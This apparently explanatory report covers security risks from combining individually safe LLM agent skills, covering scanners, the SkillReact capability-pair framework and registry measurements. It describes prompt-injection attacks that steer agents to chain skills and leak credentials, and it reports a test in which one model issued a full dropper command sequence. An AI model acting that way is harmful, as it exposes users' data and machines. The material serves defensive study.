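# Security Risks from Combining Individually Safe Agent Skills

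## Agent skills, the shared session and the review of one skill at a time

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference documents, that a language-model agent loads when a task requires it. The agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running shell commands or sending requests over the internet, and carries them out through tools. Skills are written for particular jobs, such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing code, and people share them through public registries, much as programmers share software packages.

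A user can install many skills from many authors in one agent, but security tools mostly examine each skill separately. Two skills that each satisfy a security policy can together give an agent what the policy forbids. How this happens depends on how agents run skills and what existing scanners examine.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard on 18 December 2025. Other coding agents, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor, now load skills in much the same way. So does OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026.

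A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the public document that defines the format, this file opens with a header of named fields. The header must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no prescribed form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, templates and any other files.

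An agent loads this material in stages. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a description seems to fit the task, the model reads all of that skill's SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference documents stay on disk until the task requires them. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a PDF form. The model reads the PDF skill's SKILL.md, then a second file about forms that it refers to. The model can then run a bundled Python script to extract the form fields, without loading either the script or the PDF into its context (the text it can see as it works).

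With staged loading, keeping an extra skill uses few resources, so users have little reason to remove one. Staged loading also leaves much of the selection to the model. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as deciding during a task which skills to activate, in what order, and whether to use one skill's output as another's input.

### Registries

Users get skills from code repositories, vendors' catalogs and public registries. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, is the one security researchers have measured most closely. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 33,399 listings on 20 March 2026 (a partly reconstructed figure), 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Skill authors created more of the surviving listings in March than in any other month, and by May the monthly number had fallen to a fraction of that peak.

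*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a 31 May snapshot of 67,453 skills, more than Xiong and Zhang's crawler found three weeks later. The two figures should not be read as a trend, because the snapshot includes the latest public version of each skill that had a complete security verdict, while the crawler counted active public listings. Other marketplaces are of similar size or larger. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites crawls of the skillsmp marketplace that found 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. It also cites a study that had counted 238,180 unique skills across three platforms and the code-hosting site GitHub by March 2026.

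In Xiong and Zhang's June data, 77.86% of ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment. Users may have read some of these skills without leaving feedback, but a registry cannot rely on user reviews when there are almost none, so automated scanners have to do most of the checking.

### The shared session

Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. Pandey and colleagues explain that the skill then works inside the agent's existing session, with the shell, files, network access and credentials the agent already has. The literature on combined skills generally assumes such a shared session, in which the agent can use every installed skill in one context and nothing isolates one skill from another. Some deployments add isolation or narrower permissions, so this assumption describes a common worst case.

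The specification defines "allowed-tools", an optional field in the SKILL.md header, as a list of pre-approved tools, and support for it varies between agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the field lets the model use the listed tools without asking the user for approval. Anthropic states in its documentation that the field "does not restrict which tools are available", so the model can still call every other tool under the user's ordinary permission settings. The pre-approval lapses when the user sends the next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation and can still influence what the model does. A separate Claude Code field, "disallowed-tools", removes tools while a skill is active, and it also lapses with the next message.

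Few skill authors fill in the "allowed-tools" field. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from skillsmp and ClawHub, chosen mainly from the middle of the popularity range. Of the 6,061 whose headers they could parse, 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declarations understated what the skill's files could do. They had a language model read each folder and infer its capabilities, meaning the types of operation it may perform. Half the listings showed evidence of running shell commands, 35% of reading files, 31% of sending data over the network and 13% of access to credentials. These estimates are based on text and code rather than observed behavior, and the sample does not represent either marketplace as a whole.

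Installing a skill gives no new privileges to an agent that already has a shell and a network connection. According to Pandey and colleagues, the skill gains authority to direct the agent, and its instructions and any accompanying scripts put the agent's existing privileges to use. So when researchers write that an agent inherits the capabilities of its skills, they are describing operations that the skills make readily available. An agent with no skills installed might be able to perform the same operations if asked.

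### Scanners and what they report

After ClawHavoc, a campaign that planted malicious skills on ClawHub, it became hard to argue against scanning skills before installation. Koc and colleagues report that the security firm Koi Research audited 2,857 skills there, found that 341 (about one in eight) were malicious, and later raised the count to 824 as the registry grew. The malicious skills contained hidden shell commands, password-stealing programs and reverse shells, which give an attacker remote control of a machine. A later analysis cited by Gandhi and colleagues documented 1,184 malicious packages.

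Careless or risky skills are far more common than planted ones. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from two other marketplaces in December 2025 and ran 31,132 of them through SkillScan, a detector that combines fixed rules with a language-model classifier. It flagged 26.1% for at least one of 14 vulnerability patterns. It found possible data exfiltration (the transfer of private data to outsiders) in 13.3%, and high-severity patterns that the researchers think strongly suggest malice in 5.2%. The researchers use "vulnerability" for deliberate malware, negligent code and patterns that are merely dangerous, because SkillScan cannot reliably tell these apart, so the 26.1% includes all three. When tested on skills labeled by human annotators, SkillScan had a precision of 86.7% (the share of its flags that were right) and a recall of 82.5% (the share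 of real cases it caught). The researchers also list the chaining of skills among the limits of their study's scope.

Several companies now offer per-skill scanners, which examine each skill separately before publication or installation. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* matches files against known dangerous patterns and checks chains of shell commands. With optional settings, it also traces how data moves through Python code and uses a language model to assess the instructions. It returns a list of findings with severities, and its programming interface adds a value named "is_safe", which means only that the scanner found nothing of high or critical severity. Cisco warns users that an empty report does not guarantee safety. The tool can scan a whole directory of skills in one run, but its only cross-skill check compares their descriptions for overlap and does not assess what the skills could do together.

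NVIDIA's SkillSpector likewise runs a fast rule-based stage and then, optionally, a language model. It gives each skill a risk score from 0 to 100, with a severity label and recommendations. ClawHub uses SkillSpector as one of three scanners. The second is a static analyzer, which looks for suspicious patterns in code and text without running the code. The third is VirusTotal, which pools the results of about seventy antivirus engines. An automated reviewer called ClawScan, which is a language model for nearly all skills, uses the three results and information about the skill's origin and moderation history to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. In the May snapshot, 61.9% of skills were clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The registry takes malicious skills down, so the last figure is not a reliable measure of how many attackers have ever published.

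A skill can be powerful and still be labeled clean. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that uses the user's existing login token to copy their meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawHub labeled it clean because it openly does what its description promises.

### How far the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues are from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they have a stake in both the registry and one of the scanners. They expected the three scanners to overlap substantially but found very little overlap. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Only 468 skills, 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged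 from 0.045 to 0.082.

Much of this follows from what each tool examines, as the flag rates within ClawHub's own labels show:

| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Flagged, all 67,453 skills | Flagged, 25,504 "suspicious" skills | Flagged, 206 "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, known malware, reputation of web addresses | 7.75% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 6.57% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
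| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 48.71% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

VirusTotal catches malware in bundled files, which SkillSpector mostly misses. SkillSpector catches skills with broad or poorly disclosed powers, a problem antivirus engines aren't designed to detect. The labels come from an automated reviewer that was given the scanner results, so the table shows what kinds of problems each tool catches but can't be used to determine which tool is right.

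Xiong and Zhang tried to answer that with human judgment. In their June data, an LLM-based scanner, a static analyzer and VirusTotal disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. Two annotators read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output and decided which ones warranted human review. The LLM-based scanner caught 61.06% of the skills they judged to warrant review, VirusTotal 25.11% and static analysis 21.67%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the annotators judged that 24.16% warranted review. The 180 came from a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so these rates may not hold for the registry at large. Still, three clean results provide weaker assurance than a user might expect.

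### Malicious, vulnerable and individually safe skills

Gandhi and colleagues distinguish malicious skills from vulnerable ones by the author's intent. A malicious skill contains harmful instructions or code that someone deliberately put there. A vulnerable skill contains a weakness its author did not intend, such as a command that downloads and immediately runs a script from an address whose contents may change. A registry can respond differently to each, by removing a malicious skill and asking a vulnerable skill's author to fix the weakness.

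*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls a skill individually safe if its own capabilities include none of the combinations that a given policy forbids, regardless of intent. Such a skill may still be vulnerable, or even malicious in some way the policy does not cover. Conversely, a legitimate backup tool that reads files and uploads them to the user's cloud storage would fail a policy that forbids combining file reading with sending data out. The concern is that two skills can each pass such a policy while their joint capabilities fail it.

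An attacker may be able to exploit such a combination without tampering with either skill, by steering the agent through prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request, its skills and the pages it reads as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a web page, email or document for an agent to read and follow. Gandhi and colleagues give an example with two legitimate skills. A backup skill copies the user's login keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill, written on the assumption that the folder holds only diagnostic files, uploads recent files from it to a public site. If instructions in a web page cause the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, the agent publishes the user's credentials on the internet.

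In the simplest case, two skills create a risk together without a shared folder. Wang and colleagues describe a user who installs a research assistant that only reads files and, separately, an API helper that only uses the network (an API is an interface that lets one program call another, here an online service). Suppose the policy forbids reading files in combination with sending data out. A scanner that checks each skill's folder separately passes both, because neither folder contains both operations. Once the user has installed both skills, however, the agent has instructions in one session for opening a confidential contract and for posting text to an outside server.

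## Capability profiles, forbidden patterns and the definition of a candidate pair

Wang and colleagues look for such combinations with SkillReact, their framework for measuring security risks in pairs of skills. Its policy consists of eight capabilities and ten combinations of them that count as violations.

### The eight capabilities

Two of the capabilities, file read and file write, concern files. Network outbound means sending requests or data to other machines, and network inbound means accepting connections from them. Environment read means reading environment variables, which are settings a program receives from the system and often include secret keys. Process spawn means starting another program. Credential access means obtaining passwords, keys or login tokens, and system info means collecting details about the machine itself.

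A skill's capability profile, written Cap(s), is the set of these capabilities that SkillReact attributes to it. SkillReact searches the skill's code and prose for fixed text patterns and adds a capability to the profile if either contains a match. The download command curl counts as network outbound, and so does the phrase "call an API" in the instructions. A profile can therefore include a capability that the skill never uses. Profiles also don't record how much a skill reads or where it sends data. A skill that opens one template and a skill that searches the whole disk both have file read. A skill that uploads to the user's own cloud storage and one that uploads to a stranger's server both have network outbound.

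### The ten forbidden patterns

A forbidden pattern is a set of capabilities that the policy does not allow together. The table adds a typical misuse for each.

| Pattern | Capabilities | Typical misuse | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | File read, network outbound | Sending private files to an outsider | High |
| Credential theft | Credential access, network outbound | Sending passwords or login tokens to an outsider | Critical |
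| Lethal trifecta | Credential access, file read, network outbound | Sending out both files and credentials | Critical |
| Privilege escalation | Environment read, process spawn | Starting programs with authority taken from secrets in the environment | High |
| Reverse shell | Network inbound, process spawn | Running commands on the machine from elsewhere | Critical |
| Persistent backdoor | File write, process spawn | Leaving a program on the machine that gives continued access | High |
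| Lateral movement | Credential access, network outbound, process spawn | Using stolen credentials to enter other machines | Critical |
| Environment exfiltration | Environment read, network outbound | Sending out keys stored in environment variables | High |
| System reconnaissance exfiltration | System info, network outbound | Sending out details of the machine that help to plan an attack | Medium |
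| Dropper | Network outbound, file write, process spawn | Downloading a program, saving it and running it | Critical |

Wang and colleagues drew on four sources for this list. Two are ToxicSkills, a February 2026 study of skills by the security firm Snyk, and the Agentic Skills Top 10 from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks. They took privilege escalation, the reverse shell and the persistent backdoor, which are old categories of attack, from research on Android apps. The lethal trifecta comes from the software developer Simon Willison.

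In a reverse shell, the victim's machine normally opens the connection to the attacker, which takes network outbound and process spawn. SkillReact's reverse-shell pattern has network inbound instead of network outbound, and no pattern forbids the combination of just network outbound and process spawn. A skill that fetches a script and feeds it into a shell without saving it could therefore pass.

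Three of the ten patterns never change a verdict, because each contains a shorter pattern. For instance, any profile that matches the dropper pattern already matches the persistent backdoor. Wang and colleagues keep the longer patterns because they describe different attacks. The other seven patterns have two capabilities each, so the policy reduces to two restrictions. Network outbound may not occur with file read, credential access, environment read or system info. Process spawn may not occur with environment read, file write or network inbound.

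### Willison's lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker may be able to use prompt injection to make such an agent fetch the data and send it out. In Willison's example, an assistant can use its owner's email. The attacker emails the owner a message that asks the assistant to forward any password-reset messages to another address and then delete them. The mailbox is a source of both private data and untrusted content.

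A single tool can have all three properties. Willison cites the server that lets agents use GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. The server let an agent read public issue reports that anyone could file, read private code, and propose public code changes that would contain the private material.

Willison is most worried about combinations that users assemble themselves. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the attacks he had collected, usually by closing the route the data left by. They cannot do this when users mix tools from different sources, as MCP encourages. Installing skills from many authors creates the same problem.

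SkillReact's lethal trifecta consists of credential access, file read and network outbound. The first two together stand for Willison's private data, and network outbound stands for his external communication. The pattern omits his exposure to untrusted content because Wang and colleagues treat it as a matter of how an attack reaches the agent, not as a capability of a skill. The same file-reading instructions can open the user's own notes or an attacker's document without any change to the skill's folder. A match therefore gives no information about whether an attacker can reach the agent. The pattern is also narrower than Willison's in the private data it covers, because it requires credential access, and an agent can leak a confidential contract without touching any credentials. SkillReact's plain data-exfiltration pattern covers that case.

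### One rule for skills and for sets of skills

Let F be the list of ten patterns. The policy flags an object O if its capability profile, Cap(O), contains every capability in some pattern f in F, or f ⊆ Cap(O). The object can be one skill or several skills installed together. The profile of a set of skills is the union of its members' profiles. This assumes that the skills share a session in which the agent can use all of them.

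A skill is individually safe if the policy does not flag it on its own. Skills A and B form a candidate pair (in full, a "structural compositional-risk candidate") under these conditions:

- Cap(A) contains no forbidden pattern.
- Cap(B) contains no forbidden pattern.
- Cap(A) ∪ Cap(B) contains at least one forbidden pattern.

Two of Wang and colleagues' examples, one for data exfiltration and one for the dropper, work out as follows:

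| Object | Capability profile | Forbidden patterns in it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense reader | {file read} | None | Pass |
| Productivity skill | {network outbound} | None | Pass |
| Both together | {file read, network outbound} | Data exfiltration | Flag |
| Apple Notes skill | {network outbound, process spawn} | None | Pass |
| Calendar skill | {file write, network outbound} | None | Pass |
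| Both together | {network outbound, file write, process spawn} | Dropper, persistent backdoor | Flag |

The rule is the same in every row. A per-skill scanner with this policy would apply it to four of the six objects and pass all four.

Apple Notes is a real, popular skill with 31,394 downloads. It is in all 13 dropper pairs that Wang and colleagues later tested on models, but they report no vulnerability in the skill itself. According to the profiles, it can download and run a program but not save one, while the calendar skill can download and save a program but not run it. Every dropper candidate splits file write and process spawn between its two skills, because a single skill with both would match the persistent-backdoor pattern and so not count as safe. The network capability can come from either skill or, as here, from both.

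One candidate pair may complete several patterns, and each counts as a separate pair-pattern match, so there can be more matches than pairs. The notes and calendar skills produce two matches. A skill with file read and credential access, installed beside one with network outbound, produces three: data exfiltration, credential theft and the lethal trifecta.

If a set of skills is safe, so is each of its members. Suppose S is a safe set and s is a skill in it. Every capability in Cap(s) is also in Cap(S), so any forbidden pattern in Cap(s) would also be in Cap(S), and S would not be safe. By the same reasoning, removing a skill from a set never creates a violation. The converse is false, since the expense reader and the productivity skill are each safe but the set containing both is not.

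Better scanning of single skills would not solve this if the scanner reported only a pass or a fail. Two expense readers are safe together, while an expense reader and a productivity skill are not, yet each of these skills passes on its own. The capability profiles contain the information needed to tell the safe pair from the unsafe one.

The difficulty arises because the policy forbids combinations. If every forbidden pattern were a single capability, such as a total ban on outbound network access, safe skills would always make a safe set, since any capability in the union must come from one of the members. But someone can split a pattern of two or more capabilities between two skills, and each skill will pass if the pattern contains no smaller forbidden pattern. A registry that allows file reading and network access, but not both at once, therefore has to check sets of skills. Wang and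 colleagues take the set as their unit of analysis from a more general theorem that Spera published in 2026.

### What a union of capabilities leaves out

A set of capabilities does not show the order of operations or whether one operation feeds another. A dropper has to download a program, save it and then run it. The notes and calendar skills would still be a candidate pair if one only contacted a notes service and the other only saved appointments. Wang and colleagues describe their candidates as having the ingredients of a forbidden chain and do not treat them as exploits.

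The definition also excludes some pairs that can do harm, such as the backup and debugging skills in Gandhi and colleagues' example. The debugging skill both reads files and sends them out, so SkillReact's policy would flag it even by itself, which disqualifies the pair. Candidate pairs include only the cases that a per-skill check under the same policy would miss, so detecting the rest depends on the policy's flags on single skills.

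*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) uses another definition, based on a path through several skills during a task, along which the agent carries the output of one skill into the next. It names three mechanisms that can make such a path unsafe: capability flow, trust transfer and authorization confusion. In each, an output crosses a boundary and a later step acts on it. The risk of a path π in a context h is r_π(h) = a_π(h) × q_π(h), where q_π(h) is the conditional probability that the path reaches its harmful outcome.

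Path risk can change with the task, whereas a candidate pair is a candidate in every context. Path risk is therefore closer to what users care about but harder to measure. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* estimates the risk of each mechanism from attack success rates in trials. SkillReact needs only the skills' files, so it can check every pair in a large collection without running an agent.

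### Three levels of evidence

Wang and colleagues separate three kinds of finding that a headline about "dangerous skills" could easily merge.

An individually flagged skill has a forbidden pattern in its own profile. The flag is a scanner result and does not imply bad intent.

A candidate pair consists of two skills that both passed individual safety checks. If their capability profiles are accurate, an agent with both installed has instructions or code for every operation in some forbidden pattern. A person still has to read the skills to judge whether the capabilities are real and the harm is plausible. Wang and colleagues had a reviewer do this for a sample of matches.

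A tool call is a model's request to the surrounding program to run a command or open a file, and it is evidence about the model's behavior. In the trials where Wang and colleagues gave models working tools, they counted an attempt only if the model issued a call toward the forbidden goal, not if it merely promised in writing to comply. They recorded the command but did not check whether a download succeeded or a program ran, so these trials did not establish that any attack was completed.

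No fixed conversion exists between these levels. A flagged skill cannot belong to a candidate pair. A candidate pair may remain installed in an agent for months without any model combining the two skills. A model with shell access can issue a forbidden command even when no candidate pair is present.

### Noninterference and the composition of secure systems

Long before there were agent skills, computer scientists found that secure parts can form an insecure whole. Much of this work concerned noninterference. Roughly, a system has this property if nothing that high-clearance users do affects what low-clearance users can observe. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two systems that have this property can produce a system that lacks it.

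An example with two components that count messages shows how this can happen. Each component receives secret messages, sends others at random, and at an agreed moment publicly reports whether the total it has handled is odd or even. On its own, a component reveals nothing about the secret messages it received, because one more random message could always have changed odd to even. The leak appears when the two are connected so that all their random messages go to each other and only the first component receives secret messages from outside. Every message between them raises both counts by one, so if the public reports differ, an observer knows that at least one secret message came in from outside.

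The counters leak because messages pass in both directions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no such feedback, and gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found a similar pattern for a wider class of confidentiality properties, which generally survive when systems are placed side by side or one feeds into the next, but generally do not survive feedback.

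Researchers also looked for stronger properties that would survive any connection. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) described one called restrictiveness. Systems that are each restrictive form a restrictive system when connected. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied a weaker form of noninterference that several programming tools enforce. They showed that two systems can each satisfy it and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

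These theorems do not apply directly to skills, because noninterference limits what an observer can infer, while SkillReact's policy limits which operations are available together. In both fields, however, a designer can either impose a condition on each part that is strict enough to still hold when the parts are combined, or check the assembled system. For SkillReact's kind of policy, the strict condition would ban single capabilities, and few users would accept an agent whose skills could never read a file.

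### Android apps that divide the work

Android security research provides a closer precedent. Android sandboxes each app and requires it to declare the permissions it needs, such as microphone or internet access. Kirin, a security tool that Enck and colleagues presented in 2009, checked these declarations at installation and could reject an app that requested a dangerous combination. A Kirin rule against combining microphone and internet access has the same form as one of SkillReact's forbidden patterns, but it applies to a single app.

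Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues (2011) built Soundcomber, an app designed to get around such rules. It had permission to use the microphone, as a voice-memo app would, but no internet access. It recorded the start of phone calls, recognized the automated menus of credit-card companies, and extracted the card number that the user spoke or typed. It needed another app to send the number out. Soundcomber could ask the phone's browser to open a web address containing the number, or it could use a second malicious app, Deliverer, which had internet access but no microphone access. Soundcomber could promote Deliverer through a pop-up advertisement or present it as a necessary helper.

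Android let the two apps, Soundcomber and Deliverer, communicate openly. Other researchers had recently proposed defenses that would limit this, so Schlegel and colleagues also looked for hidden channels and found several. In one, Soundcomber changed the phone's vibration setting in a coded sequence while Deliverer watched for the changes. This channel needed no permission and carried 87 bits per second. A 16-digit card number takes 54 bits, so sending one took less than a second. Schlegel and colleagues wrote that Android's permissions restricted individual applications and "not the relations between applications".

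Marforio, Ritzdorf and colleagues (2012) argued in *Analysis of the Communication between Colluding Applications on Modern Smartphones* that the installation process misleads users. Approving each app separately suggests to users that they have limited the damage each can do, which is false if two apps can combine their permissions. *Wild Android collusions* (2016) describes information theft in which one app reads the sensitive data and another sends it to a remote server, a description that fits skills almost exactly.

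The second app need not be malicious. *COVERT* (Bagheri, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an app that has permission to make phone calls and accepts requests from other apps without checking whether they have that permission too. A malicious app without the permission can then use it to dial a premium-rate number. The paper's analysis tool, also called COVERT, extracts a model of each app from its declarations and code, including any unguarded route from an outside request to a protected operation. It then checks the models together to decide whether a group of apps is safe to install on one phone. Bagheri and colleagues ran the tool on more than 500 real apps and found vulnerabilities in combinations that included some of the most popular apps.

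*MR-Droid* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis of pairs to 11,996 apps. It covered the 13 million pairs, out of about 72 million possible, that a message could link because a request one app might send matched a kind of request the other accepted. MR-Droid then ranked the links by risk, for instance by whether they carried data or gave an app the benefit of a permission it lacked. Liu, Cai and colleagues checked the pairs ranked as high-risk for collusion and found that all were true positives. Analysis of single apps had produced far too many alarms, with one earlier tool judging over 97% of the apps it studied vulnerable. Knowing which apps could communicate made the results more precise.

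### When a language model connects the parts

SkillReact takes its pairwise method from this Android research, but it has no equivalent of MR-Droid's links. Android delivers messages between apps by fixed rules, based partly on what the apps declare, so an analyst can work out many of the possible connections in advance. Skills do not have to declare which other skills they exchange data with. In a shared session, the model can take text that one skill brought into its context and use it in a request that another skill describes. SkillReact therefore has to consider every pair and rely on the union of capabilities, so it is likely to flag many pairs that would never work together.

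Connecting skills can also take much less effort than connecting phone apps. An agent can pass a whole document from one skill to another as part of its normal work, whereas Soundcomber could encode a card number in vibration settings to avoid detection. The attacker may not have to write code either. COVERT's example requires a malicious app on the phone, but in Willison's email example the attacker only has to send a message.

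However, a model may decline to make the connection. Android applies the same rules every time two apps communicate, while a model's response varies with its training, the wording of the request and the other text in its context. In one test by Wang and colleagues, one Claude model issued the full dropper sequence and another refused, although the skills and the request were the same. They conclude that researchers studying skills must measure the host model's disposition, and that this has no counterpart in COVERT-style analysis of Android apps.

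## How many pairs in a public registry are candidates, and how many are real risks

Wang and colleagues used SkillReact to count candidate pairs among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. Based on rough text matching, 22.25% of all possible pairs of individually safe skills were candidates. One reviewer then checked a sample of 200 pair-pattern matches, and from those verdicts the researchers estimate that 18.2% of all matches are real risks.

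### The ClawHub sample

The crawler found 5,128 registry entries, and Wang and colleagues managed to download 1,520 of them. Their log recorded only 286 of the 3,608 failures, and they retrieved 269 of those 286 on a later attempt. Most of the logged failures came from a source path that no longer existed and from a bug that misread author names containing hyphens. Neither cause is obviously related to what a skill does, but the causes of the other 3,322 failures were not logged. The researchers therefore assume, without having measured it, that the missing skills have similar capabilities to the ones they analyzed.

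The sample is also small relative to ClawHub. By Xiong and Zhang's counts, its 1,520 skills would be about 5% of the registry in March 2026 and 2% in June. Wang and colleagues believe theirs is the largest analysis of skill pairs so far, but *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had already examined 2,500 ClawHub skills with a method that includes a check for risky combinations.

SkillReact flagged 869 of the 1,520 skills (57.2%) individually, which left 651 safe ones. SkillScan flagged 26.1% of the skills it examined, and Snyk's ToxicSkills study reported 36%. SkillReact's share is higher partly because its policy flags any skill that both reads files and contacts other machines, which many ordinary skills do, and partly because it assigns capabilities generously.

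### How text patterns assign capabilities

SkillReact assigns a capability if it finds a single match in a skill's code or prose, and some of its text patterns are very broad. The patterns for network outbound include any web address, the phrase "upload data" and the word "exfiltrate", so a skill can receive that label just for linking to its own documentation or telling the agent never to exfiltrate anything. For each match, SkillReact saves the file name, the pattern and 40 characters of text on either side so that a person can check it later.

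Some of these errors are easy to detect. Across the candidate pairs, 9.2% of the matched passages had a negating word nearby, as in "no API keys needed". The share was 26.4% for process spawn and 22.8% for environment read, but 1.9% for network outbound.

As a broader check, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the capabilities of 50 skills and compared its labels with SkillReact's. The average Cohen's kappa over the eight capabilities was 0.169. Kappa was highest for network outbound, at 0.50, but only 0.03 for file read and −0.06 for system info, which is slightly worse than chance. If two raters each gave a label to half of the skills, they would agree on 50% of the skills by chance, so a kappa of 0.50 would correspond to 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.03 to 51.5%.

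The researchers use a common scale on which kappa values below 0.2 mean "slight" agreement. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on laboratory testing, favors a stricter scale by McHugh, on which values up to 0.20 mean no agreement and even 0.50 is weak. Kappa cannot show which rater is wrong, and 50 skills are too few to judge the rarer capabilities. But for file read, one of the two capabilities in the most common forbidden pattern, SkillReact and the model agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

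Other studies reported lower rates of network use than SkillReact, which found outbound network access in 70.5% of its sample. Xiong and Zhang, who also used text patterns and counted web addresses, found evidence of network access in 57.06% of the 64,324 ClawHub skills they could read. They say their detector still needs validation. Pandey and colleagues used a language model and found evidence of sending data over the network in 31% of listings from two marketplaces. The samples and definitions differ, so these figures do not measure SkillReact's error, but they suggest its network label is broad.

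### Candidate pairs by pattern

The 651 safe skills form 651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs. Of these, 47,075 contain at least one forbidden pattern, a candidate rate of 22.25%. Wang and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 19.98% to 24.61% with a bootstrap, in which they drew skills at random from their own data, with replacement, and recalculated the rate 1,000 times. The interval accounts for chance in which skills were sampled, but not for wrong labels or any systematic difference between the skills they downloaded and the ones they missed.

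The rate was lower among authors with more skills, at 20.29% for those with at least two and 17.95% for those with at least five.

No safe skill has both capabilities in a two-capability pattern, so each matching pair combines a skill from the group with one capability and a skill from the group with the other. The number of matching pairs is therefore the product of the two group sizes. The last column shows the only set of group sizes that fits the published counts.

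| Pattern | Candidate pairs | Share of the 47,075 | How the count arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 33,708 | 71.6% | 159 skills with file read × 212 with network outbound |
| Environment exfiltration | 17,808 | 37.8% | 84 with environment read × 212 with network outbound |
| Credential theft | 13,568 | 28.8% | 64 with credential access × 212 with network outbound |
| Lethal trifecta | 6,996 | 14.9% | 33 with both file read and credential access × 212 with network outbound |
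| System reconnaissance exfiltration | 2,968 | 6.3% | 14 with system info × 212 with network outbound |
| Privilege escalation | 1,176 | 2.5% | 84 with environment read × 14 with process spawn |
| Persistent backdoor | 1,022 | 2.2% | 73 with file write × 14 with process spawn |
| Dropper | 797 | 1.7% | The persistent-backdoor pairs that also have network outbound |
| Lateral movement | 779 | 1.7% | The credential-theft pairs that also have process spawn |
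| Reverse shell | 56 | 0.1% | 4 with network inbound × 14 with process spawn |

There are 78,878 pair-pattern matches in all, or about 1.7 per candidate pair, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Skills that use the network and skills that handle private information are both common, which mostly explains the overall candidate rate. About a third of the safe skills (212) have network outbound. Another third (between 215 and 220) have at least one of file read, credential access, environment read and system info. No skill can be in both groups and still count as safe. The chance that two randomly chosen safe skills include one from each group is about 2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 22%.

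Data exfiltration is the most important of the ten patterns. Without it, the candidate rate for the same 651 skills would be 12.46%. Nearly 21,000 pairs are candidates only because one skill reads files and the other uses the network.

Because the counts are products, one wrong label can add many false pairs. If SkillReact wrongly gives the network label to a skill that has no other capability, that skill forms a data-exfiltration match with each of the 159 file readers and appears in more than 200 candidate pairs in total. Errors on the two sides of a pair also compound. If two-thirds of the network labels and half of the file-read labels were correct, both labels would be correct in only a third of the data-exfiltration pairs.

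### Why 22.25% is not a strict upper bound

Generous labeling can remove candidate pairs as well as add them. Extra labels cause some skills to fail the individual check, and every pair that includes such a skill is then left out of the count. The candidate rate is therefore not necessarily a ceiling, as Wang and colleagues call it. They expect generous labeling to produce too many candidates rather than too few, which would be right if the pool of safe skills were fixed.

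Incorrect network labels could affect many skills. SkillReact gave the network label to about 1,072 of the 1,520 skills, and only 212 of those are in the safe pool. The other 860 or so make up nearly all of the 869 skills it flagged. Suppose 100 of them got the network label from a documentation link and can really only read files. Removing the incorrect labels would move these 100 skills into the safe pool, where they would form 21,200 new candidate pairs with the 212 network skills already there, and the candidate rate would rise to 24.2%.

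The researchers' tests show the same effect on a small scale. When they removed the patterns for environment read and recalculated which skills were safe, the candidate rate rose by half a percentage point. They attribute such increases to the change in the pool rather than to greater risk. But because removing labels can raise the rate, the measured rate is not an upper bound on what accurate labels would give.

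SkillReact can also miss capabilities, for example when a skill describes an upload in words that are not on SkillReact's list. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. Their audit covered only pairs that SkillReact had flagged, so it could find false alarms but not missed pairs.

### The audit of 200 matches

To find out how many matches were real, Wang and colleagues drew 20 at random for each of the ten patterns. These 200 matches came from 198 different pairs. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, judged every match separately. Each model received the SKILL.md files of both skills, the capabilities SkillReact had assigned, the matched snippets and the pattern's definition.

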